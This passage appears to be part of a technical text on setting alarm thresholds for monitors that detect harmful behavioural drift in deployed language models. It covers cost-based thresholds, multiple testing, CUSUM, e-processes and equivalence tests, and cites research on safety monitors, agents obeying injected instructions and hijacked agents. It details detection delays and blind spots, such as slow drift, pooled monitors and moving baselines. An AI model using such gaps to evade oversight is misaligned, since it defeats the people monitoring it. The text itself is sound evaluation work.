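Fixed thresholds taken from other fields have the same problem. Lenders use the population stability index, with a conventional alarm threshold of 0.2, to check whether their customers have changed. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) applied this rule to unchanged census data for 30 simulated days. It raised a false alarm every day with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than one with 250.

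### Why the ROC curve does not choose a threshold

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of changed cases that raise an alarm against the share of unchanged cases that do. In the example with 400 prompts and a true rise of 3.8 points, a threshold of 2.5 points detects 80% of changed cases and raises false alarms in 5% of unchanged ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.9 points increases these shares to 89% and 11%, and the curve does not show which threshold is better.

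AUROC, the area under the curve, is even less help. It is the probability that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, which is 0.96 in this example. It averages over all thresholds, including those with false alarm rates of 50% or more, which hardly any evaluator would use.

Gao's experiments show how misleading AUROC can be as a guide to how many cases a detector will catch. One detector, for high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Another, which predicted refusals, had a lower AUROC of 0.935 but caught 72%. A third, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the result as inconclusive.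 The third detector's AUROC was also for single attempts, whereas its alarm covered sets of ten attempts at the same task, any one of which could set it off.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

To choose a point on the ROC curve, the evaluator needs to know how likely a harmful change is and what each kind of error costs. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has changed harmfully. Let f₁(x) be the probability density of a reading x if it has changed, and f₀(x) the density if it has not. After the test, the odds of a change are:

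π f₁(x) / [(1 − π) f₀(x)]

Raising an alarm costs C_F if the model has not changed, and staying silent costs C_M if it has. An alarm has the lower expected cost when C_M times the probability of change exceeds C_F times the probability of no change. Rearranging gives the rule:

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > C_F (1 − π) / (C_M π)

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a reading is if the model's behaviour has changed than if only chance is at work. The evaluator should set a higher alarm threshold for this ratio when false alarms do more damage or harmful changes are rarer.

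The table applies this rule to the test with 400 prompts, under the assumptions that 1% of updates are harmful and that a harmful update raises the compliance rate by 3.8 points.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold (points) | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5% | 63% |
| 36 | 2.5 | 5% | 80% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 11% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 38% | 99% |

Under these assumptions, the conventional 5% false alarm rate is the best choice only if missing a harmful update is about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a day of an engineer's time and a missed change could contribute to a death, 5% is far too strict a limit. But a false alarm rate of 38% would still be tiresome, and an evaluator in this position would do better to run a larger test.

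In practice, evaluators often don't know the probabilities or how bad each kind of error would be, and harmful drift varies in size. They can then use the Neyman-Pearson approach, which sets a limit on the false alarm rate and looks for the test with the highest power within that limit. The best test again compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, as *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains, but the limit now determines the threshold. Choosing a limit therefore implies a judgement about how bad false alarms are compared with missed changes, even if the evaluator never states it.

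The same is true of other common choices. In *Nautilus Compass*, Wang (2026) sets the threshold of a drift detector for coding agents by maximising Youden's J, the share of changed cases caught minus the share of unchanged cases flagged. This is equivalent to setting the right side of the cost rule to 1. If 1% of cases are harmful, it treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Wang chose the threshold on 100 invented prompts after using the detector's errors on those prompts to improve it, and acknowledges that its AUROC of 0.92 on them does not show how well it would do on new prompts.

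Researchers can sometimes measure the harm false alarms do. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines warnings inserted into a model's reasoning when a monitor flags a possible error. In Llama-3.1-8B, false warnings disrupted 13.0% of sound derivations in one mode and 22.8% in another. For the warnings to do more good than harm, at least 56.0% of them had to be correct in the first mode and 58.9% in the second.

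Some responses to an alarm are also more disruptive than others, which is a reason to have more than one threshold. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, a human reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning when the score exceeds the threshold. The agent goes offline only if the score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or the warning remains unresolved for a set period (two days for the riskiest agents). They chose 1.5 as a default and did not derive it from the consequences of each response.

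### Most alarms are false when harmful changes are rare

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 updates, of which 1% are harmful, using a test with 90% power and a 5% false alarm rate. The test raises an alarm for 9 of the 10 harmful updates and about 49 of the 990 harmless ones. The alarm's precision, meaning the share of alarms that are true, is therefore only about 15% (9 of roughly 58). The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only one of the roughly 940 updates that raise no alarm is harmful.

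A higher threshold on the same test improves precision but misses more harmful updates. These figures assume bell-shaped scatter.

| False alarm rate | Power | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 73% | 7.3 | 9.9 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 4.3 | 1.0 | 81% |

Retesting is usually a better remedy. If the developer repeats the test on the 58 flagged updates and acts only when both tests raise an alarm, about 8 true alarms and 2 or 3 false ones remain. Precision rises to 77%, and fewer than 6% of updates need a second test. But this calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If a judge misclassifies a harmless change in writing style as misconduct, it will probably do so again, so the second test should use new prompts and, ideally, a different judge.

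A detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision, because AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful changes are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with demonstrating this. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of agents were under attack.

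### Limiting false alarms or missed detections

Most methods limit the false alarm rate, and the miss rate then depends on the quality of the test. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same kind of calibration can limit either rate. The paper's monitor checks a single answer or conversation as it unfolds rather than comparing two versions of a model, but setting its threshold involves the same trade-off. At each step, a second model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ, so a higher threshold means more alarms.

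To limit false alarms, they take n outputs that are known to be safe and count how many would raise an alarm at each possible λ. If R is that share and ε is the budget, they choose the highest λ for which:

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 safe outputs and a false alarm budget of 5%, at most 4 may raise an alarm, which agrees with the conformal rule described earlier. This version keeps the false alarm rate within budget on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version replaces the left side with an upper confidence bound on the true false alarm rate, which keeps that rate within budget for all but a small, chosen share of calibration sets.

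They tested both versions on three tasks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, "unsafe" meant a wrong solution, and the verifier scored each step of the reasoning. The other two tasks involved harmful content, in single exchanges (FineHarm) and in longer conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers (Anthropic's red-teaming data). False alarms stayed within the limits on all three tasks.

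Power depended mainly on the verifier. On FineHarm, where the verifier was trained to detect harm in unfinished answers, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs. On the red-teaming data, where the verifier was the general-purpose safety classifier Llama Guard, it caught fewer than 80%. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes less compute, cut power from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate of about 30%.

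The simple threshold also compared well with e-valuator, a more complex method that accumulates evidence from step to step. E-valuator caught more wrong solutions on MATH, but much later than the simple threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through a solution. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its false alarm limit at the two strictest settings for the weaker of the two models that wrote the solutions.

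To limit missed detections, Schirmer and colleagues reverse the procedure. They take outputs known to be unsafe, measure the share that would raise no alarm, and choose the lowest λ that keeps this share within a set limit. They tested this only on MATH. Missed detections stayed within the limit, but a strict limit caused many false alarms. The false alarm rate was higher with Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than with Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Schirmer and colleagues link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. But the false alarm rate is the share of correct solutions that raise an alarm, so having more correct solutions does not in itself increase it. Claude's rare mistakes may be harder for the verifier to distinguish from correct work, or there may have been too few of them to calibrate the threshold well.

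A single threshold can guarantee a limit on one kind of error, but the rate of the other then depends on the quality of the signal. To meet strict limits on both, an evaluator needs a better verifier or, in a drift test, more prompts. The evaluator can limit false alarms using only an unchanged model, but needs examples of harmful changes to limit missed ones. Both guarantees depend on live data resembling the calibration data, and thresholds often fail in new domains.

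### Testing many behaviours at once

If 50 independent tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on an unchanged model is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests, keeps that chance at or below 5%. But it raises the smallest drift that a one-sided test can detect with 80% power from about 2.5 standard errors to 3.9. Restoring the original sensitivity would take about 2.5 times as many prompts for each behaviour.

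Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when behaviours vary together. If a run with more insults also tends to contain more threats, the two tests will tend to give false alarms on the same runs, so fewer runs will have at least one. The evaluator can account for this by calibrating on the maximum. For each null run, they divide every behaviour's drift score by its standard error and record only the highest result. The threshold is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. It will be close to Bonferroni's if the behaviours are independent and lower if they are correlated. Gao similarly calibrates on the highest score in each set of repeated attempts at one task.

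Another option is to limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit. It then flags the first k behaviours. Suppose the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0008, 0.0017, 0.0028, 0.0039 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. With a limit of 5%, the procedure flags four behaviours, while Bonferroni flags one. The procedure suits changes such as emergent misalignment, which can affect many behaviours together. Its standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated.

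A test can keep false alarms at the intended rate and still miss most real changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set thresholds on 2,000 shuffled sequences so that the overall false alarm rate across its measures was 5%, then checked them on 2,000 others. The best configuration detected only 6.7% of real changes, little more than it would have flagged by chance.

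The evaluator can give more of the false alarm budget to the most dangerous behaviours. Suppose 3 of the 50 behaviours could cause a catastrophe. If these three share 4 percentage points of the 5% budget and the other 47 share the remaining point, the minimum detectable drift falls from 3.9 to 3.1 standard errors for the three dangerous behaviours and rises to 4.4 for the rest. The overall false alarm rate still cannot exceed 5%, provided the evaluator fixes the division before seeing the results.

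## How does continuous monitoring change the threshold?

The thresholds described so far suit a single comparison between two versions of a model. A deployed model can change on any day, so its operator may want to test it daily. Suppose the operator runs a fresh test each day with a 5% false alarm rate, and the model never changes. The chance of going *d* days without an alarm is 0.95^*d*, which is 49% after two weeks, 21% after 30 days and 1% after 90. Over a year the operator would get about 18 false alarms on average.

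Overlapping tests have the same problem. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a judge model repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. After every new score, Li compared the most recent scores with the baseline and raised an alarm at the 5% level, which is common practice in industry. When the judge had not changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. When the judge changed partway through, the alarm went off before the change in 16 of the 60 runs on the first dataset.

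Testing less often reduces false alarms but leaves the model unwatched for longer. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied companies that sell access to the same openly available models. In one simulation, a provider's quality could slip below an acceptable level between tests. With a test every 100 queries, 3.7% of queries went to a provider below that level, compared with 38.6% when tests were 1,600 queries apart. Adding a monitor that checked every scored answer between tests reduced the share to between 0.3% and 0.5%.

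The operator could instead apply the Bonferroni correction and divide the 5% among 365 daily tests. In a one-sided test, this raises the threshold from 1.6 to 3.6 standard errors and the minimum detectable drift from 2.5 to 4.5. Each test also ignores the results from earlier days, so a small drift could produce slightly bad results every day for weeks without any one of them reaching the threshold.

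### How CUSUM adds up evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one answer to the next. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection. The evaluator first specifies the probability of each possible answer *x* under the old behaviour, p₀(*x*), and under the drift they want to catch, p₁(*x*). After each answer, they update a running sum *S*:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)])

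The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a level *h*. The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio from the previous section. Taking its logarithm lets the evaluator add up evidence instead of multiplying it.

Suppose a model gives bad answers 1% of the time, and the evaluator wants to catch a rise to 3%. A bad answer is three times as likely after the rise, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the sum, *S*. An acceptable answer is slightly less likely after the rise (97% instead of 99%), so it subtracts 0.02. If a second bad answer comes 20 answers after the first, *S* reaches about 1.8, and returning to zero takes about 90 acceptable answers in a row. On average, each answer lowers *S* by 0.009 when 1% of answers are bad and raises it by 0.013 when 3% are bad.

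The reset at zero keeps the monitor responsive. Without it, 10,000 answers from an unchanged model would lower the sum to about −92, and a later drift would have to bring the sum back up to zero before it could start moving towards the alarm threshold. With the reset, the sum never has to rise by more than *h* to trigger an alarm.

Because the sum keeps resetting to zero, a chance cluster of bad answers will eventually lift it to *h* and cause a false alarm. Evaluators therefore describe CUSUM by its average run length, the average number of answers an unchanged model gives before a false alarm.

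With an average run length of 10,000 answers, the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 is about 63%, because the intervals between false alarms vary widely. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (Nie and Yue, 2026) therefore treats the average run length and the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period as separate measures. Keeping that probability at 5% over 10,000 answers would require an average run length of about 195,000.

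### How long detection takes

The detection delay is the number of answers between the start of a drift and the alarm. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the standard approximation:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old. It is the average amount that one answer from the changed model adds to the log-likelihood ratio, so it measures how much evidence each answer provides. For a failure rate that rises from p₀ to p₁:

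D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

Setting *h* to the logarithm of the desired average run length guarantees an average at least that long. After the drift begins, the sum rises by about *D* per answer, so it needs about *h*/*D* answers to reach *h*, which gives the approximation.

For one false alarm per 10,000 answers, *h* is ln 10,000, or 9.2. A rise from 1% to 3% has a *D* of 0.0132, so the delay is about 700 answers. A rise from 1% to 1.5% has a *D* of 0.0011, so the delay is about 8,400 answers.

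This choice of *h* is cautious. Each answer changes the sum only slightly, so neighbouring values of *S* are nearly the same, and 10,000 answers provide far fewer than 10,000 separate chances of a false alarm. In the 3% case, an *h* of 9.2 gives a true average run length of more than a million answers. An evaluator can simulate the unchanged model to find the *h* that gives an average run length of 10,000. It is about 4.2, which cuts the delay to about 270 answers. The table gives both delays, using a closer approximation for the last column. Each row assumes a CUSUM designed for that row's drift.

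| Failure rate after the drift (before: 1%) | *D* per answer | Delay with *h* = 9.2 | Delay with *h* tuned to a run length of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0413 | 220 | 110 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 700 | 270 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,400 | 670 |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 8,400 | 1,500 |

The minimum detectable drift therefore depends on how long the operator can wait. If a judge scores 100 answers a day, the tuned monitor detects a rise in the rate of bad answers to 3% in about three days and a rise to 1.5% in about 15. An operator who has to act within three days cannot rely on detecting the smaller drift. The smaller drift also produces more bad answers before the alarm, about 23 among those scored compared with 8.

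The evaluator has to choose in advance the failure rate, p₁, that the CUSUM is designed to detect. A CUSUM designed for a large drift can miss a smaller one indefinitely, even if the evaluator never meant to tolerate it. With p₁ set to 3%, the sum falls on average as long as the failure rate is below about 1.8%, so a model that stays at 1.5% will trigger an alarm only if its bad answers happen to cluster.

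Nie and Yue note that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for a given average run length, but only if the evaluator knows both distributions. The standard result also assumes independent observations. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that this is often untrue of deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and a conversation's history shapes what comes next. If bad answers tend to come in clusters, a threshold calculated for independent answers will give too many false alarms. Nie and Yue account for this by calibrating on resampled blocks of consecutive readings, which preserves the clusters.

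### Betting against "no change"

Operators who want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm can use an e-process. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the model has changed. If the model has not changed, the odds are fair, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

In the 1% example, a gambler who bets on a rise to 3% triples their wealth after each bad answer and keeps about 98% of it after each acceptable one. If the failure rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98, which equals 1. If the rate has risen to 3%, the wealth tends to grow.

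Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the chance of this wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α if the model's behaviour has not changed, a result now called Ville's inequality. An operator who raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. The bound holds because the game is fair, so gamblers who follow a rule of stopping at 20 still have an average wealth of at most 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would exceed 1.

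The operator can therefore check the result after every answer and stop at any time, for any reason. An ordinary 5% test is valid only if the operator fixes the stopping point in advance, as *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains. Richter and colleagues based their auditing test for behavioural shift on the same betting principle.

This guarantee slows the response to drifts that begin late. If the failure rate is 3% from the start, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 230 answers. But if the model first gives 1,000 answers at the old rate, the wealth typically shrinks to about 0.0001, and it then takes about 930 answers at the new rate to reach 20. After 10,000 answers at the old rate, it takes about 7,200.

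CUSUM handles late drift by restarting the test at each new answer. Its sum equals the logarithm of the highest wealth among many gamblers, who each start at a different answer and bet that the model has changed. After a late drift, the most recent gamblers get rich quickly. But because new gamblers keep starting, one will eventually get lucky even if the model hasn't changed, so CUSUM cannot guarantee a low chance of a false alarm over the model's lifetime.

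Evaluators can reduce the delay without giving up the guarantee. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes bets based on the size of the drift estimated from earlier data, and combinations of e-processes that start at different times. A weighted sum of e-processes is still an e-process if the weights add up to 1, so the gambler can divide the initial unit among many starting times. Each e-process that starts late then has only a small stake, and needs more evidence to raise an alarm than one that had the whole unit.

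The choice between the two kinds of monitor depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm takes a product offline and the model will be replaced within a year, the operator may prefer a 5% lifetime limit. If someone only has to read 50 answers after an alarm, a false one every few months takes little staff time, and CUSUM's quicker response to late changes is more useful.

No method does best in every published comparison. Li tested an e-process and a calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, on a real switch between two versions of Google's Gemini used as a judge. The new version scored more generously, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The e-process detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. The e-process's false alarm rate was about 3%. In *CURA* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that operate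 computers, replacing CUSUM with a betting method kept false alarms at 9.7%, within a 10% limit. The betting method raised alarms earlier than CUSUM but caught fewer failing runs.

Both kinds of guarantee fail if the "no change" assumption does not describe normal operation. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through e-detectors, which use e-processes to control the average run length. The detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running the deployed monitor on clean data for as long as it will run in practice and reporting how many alarms it raises, even when a theorem appears to make this unnecessary.

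### Delays measured on language models

A continuous monitor needs a steady supply of scored answers, and reliable scores are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few reliable labels with many cheap ones from a second model. The second model labels a large batch of answers, and also a small batch that has reliable labels. The evaluator measures the average difference between the two sets of labels on the small batch and uses it to correct the error rate estimated from the large one. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, although a better model makes it more precise.

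The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment, called the running risk. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on this rate exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, which limits the chance of ever raising an alarm while the running risk stays within the tolerance. The default limit is 25%, much more lenient than the usual 5%.

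In their language-model experiment, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from five public test sets. Each step provided one reliable label and 15 labels from a labelling model. From step 200 they introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model had answered them wrongly. The running risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500. With only the reliable labels, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding the model's labels therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220, which is useful but still leaves a long delay. A better labelling model helped more, with the alarm coming at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the least capable model they tried.

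Some of the delay comes from averaging over the model's whole life. If the error rate jumps at step 200, the average takes 80 more steps to pass the limit. If the same jump comes after 2,000 good steps, the average takes 800 more, because it contains ten times as much old data. An operator who cares about current behaviour should monitor only recent steps or use a method that restarts, such as CUSUM.

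Itkin measured delays on a much shorter timescale, using a monitor to detect where a hallucination (a passage that the source material does not support) begins within a single generated text. Human annotators had marked at least one hallucination in 943 of the 2,700 test texts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the monitor received 33 measurements, such as the probability the model had assigned to it. Itkin estimated that these measurements provide a divergence of about 3.5 per token. With an average run length of 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

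Real detectors were much slower. Because no one knows the true likelihood ratio for 33 related measurements, Itkin trained a neural network to estimate it and fed the result into a CUSUM. This learned CUSUM took 11.5 tokens on average to detect a hallucination, and a simple linear classifier took 30.8. But these averages include only the hallucinations each detector caught, 24% and 31% of the total respectively. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average was between 56 and 66 tokens. The false alarm setting was also lenient, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens.

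The network compressed the 33 measurements into one score, which reduced the evidence per token from 3.5 to 0.78. With the lower figure, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining difference arises because the formula does not account for the strong correlation between neighbouring scores. Recalibrating the scores or adding more measurements did not help. An evaluator who uses the formula to plan a monitor should therefore estimate *D* from the score that the monitor will use, because most of the evidence in the answers may be lost when a judge or classifier scores them.

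### When the "normal" data are deteriorating

Calibration requires examples of normal behaviour, which can be hard to find in long conversations. The detectors in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* caught few changes in shuffled sequences. The paper also tested them on conversations of 100 turns. Each turn gave the model new facts about a budget, a warehouse, a laboratory or a project, and then asked a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 such conversations. In 12 of the 30, the difficulty stayed constant so that they could serve as normal data. In the other 18, it changed at scheduled points to test the detectors.

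Accuracy fell in all the models, from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not become harder. The models did much better when each prompt contained a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation so far. With easy questions throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 82% to 86% with the summary and 10% to 14% with the full history.

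Calibration required keeping false alarms on the "normal" conversations to 5%, but accuracy in these conversations was falling steeply. For most settings, no accuracy threshold met the target. Detectors that used other measures, such as the coherence of the model's reasoning, caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

Some of those measures were also poor guides to accuracy. In GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. The model had misunderstood the situation and reasoned consistently from that misunderstanding, so a monitor that looked for increasingly erratic answers would have missed the fall in accuracy.

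The main monitor in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* had a further delay. It averaged 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages while it established a baseline, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the scheduled changes came at turn 34. A later analysis used a CUSUM without this waiting period on the conversations with correct summaries, where accuracy did not collapse. It caught 13 of 18 scheduled changes in GPT-4o-mini, with no false alarms in 12 stable conversations, and 14 of 18 in Llama-3 70B, with three false alarms. But this CUSUM tracked accuracy, which can be measured only if the right answers are known. The same method caught five of 18 changes in each model when it tracked coherence, which can be measured without them.

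Even with good data on normal behaviour, one conversation contains little evidence. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a single average over 20 turns can detect drops of 24 percentage points or more, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. If the monitor checks the average at each of 67 turns and divides the 5% false alarm rate among those checks, the minimum rises to 38 points. In simulations of the detectors themselves, the minimum was about 50 points, while the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points.

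In simulations, averaging six conversations at the same turn lowered the smallest detectable change to about 20 points, and averaging 18 lowered it to about 10. A CUSUM on groups of six detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both models used for validation. However, each model had only two groups of stable conversations for checking false alarms. Even if neither group had raised a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate would have been 78%.

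Pooling works when all the answers drift together, but it can hide a drift that affects only some of them. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder version of this change, however many answers the expensive judge scored, but separate monitors for each topic detected it. An operator who suspects that a change may affect only medical questions, for instance, should monitor those separately, although the threshold for each group will be higher.

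### Slow drift and moving baselines

A monitor that compares each week with the previous one can miss a slow drift. Suppose a model's failure rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and a judge scores 2,000 answers each week. At the start, a weekly comparison at the 5% level has about a 9% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. Later comparisons are not much more likely to detect the drift, because the difference between one week and the next remains 0.1 points even as the failure rate passes 6% within a year. If the operator instead compares each week with the first, the difference after ten weeks is a full percentage point, and that week's test has about an 83% chance of detecting it.

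CUSUM with a fixed baseline also accumulates evidence of a slow drift, but only once the drift is large enough. If the failure rate rises from 1% by 0.1 points per 1,000 answers, a CUSUM designed for 3% does not start to climb on average until the rate passes 1.8%, after about 8,000 answers. Designing it for a smaller drift makes it start sooner but respond more slowly to sudden changes. Operators who want to catch both can run two monitors and divide the allowed false alarms between them. He et al. found a similar limitation in their own detector, which worked better on sudden drops in quality than on gradual ones.

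Fixed baselines can also mislead because the requests people send change. If more users begin to ask about medicine, the failure rate may rise even though the model answers each kind of question exactly as before. Xie cites work on monitoring groups of AI agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn and their inputs adapt. An operator can distinguish a change in the model from a change in requests by regularly testing the current model on a fixed set of prompts as well as monitoring live use. If failures rise only in live use, a change in requests is the more likely explanation, though the model may also have changed on requests that the fixed set does not cover.

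The judge can drift as well, especially if its provider updates it without notice. Li used a fixed set of human-rated answers to detect this. The monitored model does not affect those answers, so their scores can change only if the judge does. When Li told the judge to mark more strictly, scores fell, and the main monitor sometimes raised an alarm as if the product had got worse. Li attributed the change to the judge if scores on the fixed answers also triggered an alarm, either before the main monitor's alarm or within 300 answers after it. This rule led to the change being wrongly attributed to the product in 10 of 120 runs on one dataset and in none on the other.

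The check on the judge has to detect a change before the main monitor raises its alarm. In the experiment with an artificial change to the judge, Li first used 200 fixed answers and rescored one after every five new answers. With this setup, the system never mistook a change in the judge for a change in the product on the first dataset. With 50 fixed answers and one rescored after every 20 new ones, it made that mistake in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor raised its alarm long before the fixed answers had provided enough evidence of a change in the judge.

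After a genuine change, the operator may need a new baseline, and Xie notes that guarantees based on the old one may no longer hold. Resetting the baseline automatically is risky. If an operator accepts drifts of up to 1 percentage point and resets the baseline every three months, the failure rate can rise by 4 points in a year without ever exceeding the tolerance. The operator can prevent this by keeping the original baseline and limiting the total drift from it.

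## How much change can be tolerated before it counts as a breach?

Limiting the total drift from the original baseline requires deciding how much drift to allow. If the limit is zero, an update that does the same harm can pass or fail depending on the number of prompts tested, because almost any update alters a model's behaviour slightly and a large enough test will detect the difference. Suppose an update raises the compliance rate from 5% to 5.2%. With 400 prompts per version, a one-sided 5% test raises an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an unchanged model. With 100,000 prompts it raises an alarm about 65% of the time, and with a million practically always.

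Tests of real models also show that a detectable difference can be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved logic puzzles in English and Korean. Paired tests found a difference between the languages for four models, of at most 4.8 percentage points. Each model's performance in the two languages still counted as equivalent, because the puzzles' designers accepted differences of up to 10 points. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) recommends calculating two numbers, one for how far the answers have shifted and another for whether chance could explain the shift.

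With a tolerance, the test checks whether the model's behaviour has drifted by more than a set amount. If the evaluator accepts a drift of up to τ, the alarm threshold becomes τ + 1.645 standard errors and the minimum detectable drift becomes τ + 2.49 standard errors. With 400 prompts and a tolerance of 1 point, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.5 points and the minimum detectable drift from 3.8 to 4.8. Adding prompts shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the tolerance, so even a test with a million prompts would not flag the rise to 5.2%.

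*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) applies such a threshold, for example 10 points, to the change from one saved version of a model to the next. Because each version is compared only with the one before it, a model could get 9 points worse with every version without triggering an alarm.

### Why "no significant change" is not evidence of safety

A test with a tolerance treats drift as acceptable unless the data show that it exceeds the tolerance. Small tests rarely show this, so a developer who wants a clean result has a reason to test less. Even with no tolerance, a model whose compliance rate has doubled from 5% to 10% still passes about two times in three when each version is tested on 50 prompts.

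Equivalence tests remove that incentive. The evaluator chooses a bound, *m*, and assumes the drift is at least that large. The model passes only if the data rule this out, which *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes as shifting the burden of proof. The usual procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), uses one test at the 5% level to check that the drift is below +*m* and another to check that it is above −*m*. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the drift lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. If only an increase would be harmful, the upper test is enough, and medical researchers call it a non-inferiority test.

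Suppose the baseline version complies with 20 of 400 harmful requests and the current version with 28. The rise of 2 percentage points is below the alarm threshold of 2.5, so an evaluator would ordinarily report no significant change. But the 90% interval runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 4.8. The data support a claim that the rate rose by less than 5 points, but not that it rose by less than 3. With the same rates on only 100 prompts per version, the interval would extend to a rise of 7.5 points, and the data would support neither claim.

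Developers often claim equivalence without such a test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a model performs as well after compression, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory. None of the claims had a margin declared in advance, and five came with too little information for a reader to assess them numerically. Singh calculates how many prompts such a claim needs with the same formula as for detecting a drift, replacing the drift δ with the bound *m*.

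The calculation assumes that the true drift is zero. In that case, when both versions answer the same prompts, the variance equals the share of prompts on which they disagree. If the model has drifted halfway to the bound, the evaluator needs four times as many prompts to show that the drift is below the bound. Singh gives the power as 80%, which is correct for a one-sided test. When both checks have to succeed and the true drift is zero, the power is 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 39% more prompts.

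A model can also change which requests it gets wrong while its overall error rate stays the same. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found average scores only 0.58 points apart. Yet the first version solved about 9% of the problems that the second got wrong, and the second solved nearly as many that the first got wrong. With that much disagreement, establishing that the two versions are equivalent within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. In a safety test, an updated model might stop explaining how to pick locks and start explaining how to build bombs, with no change in its compliance rate. An evaluator who cares about the difference needs a separate bound for the more dangerous requests.

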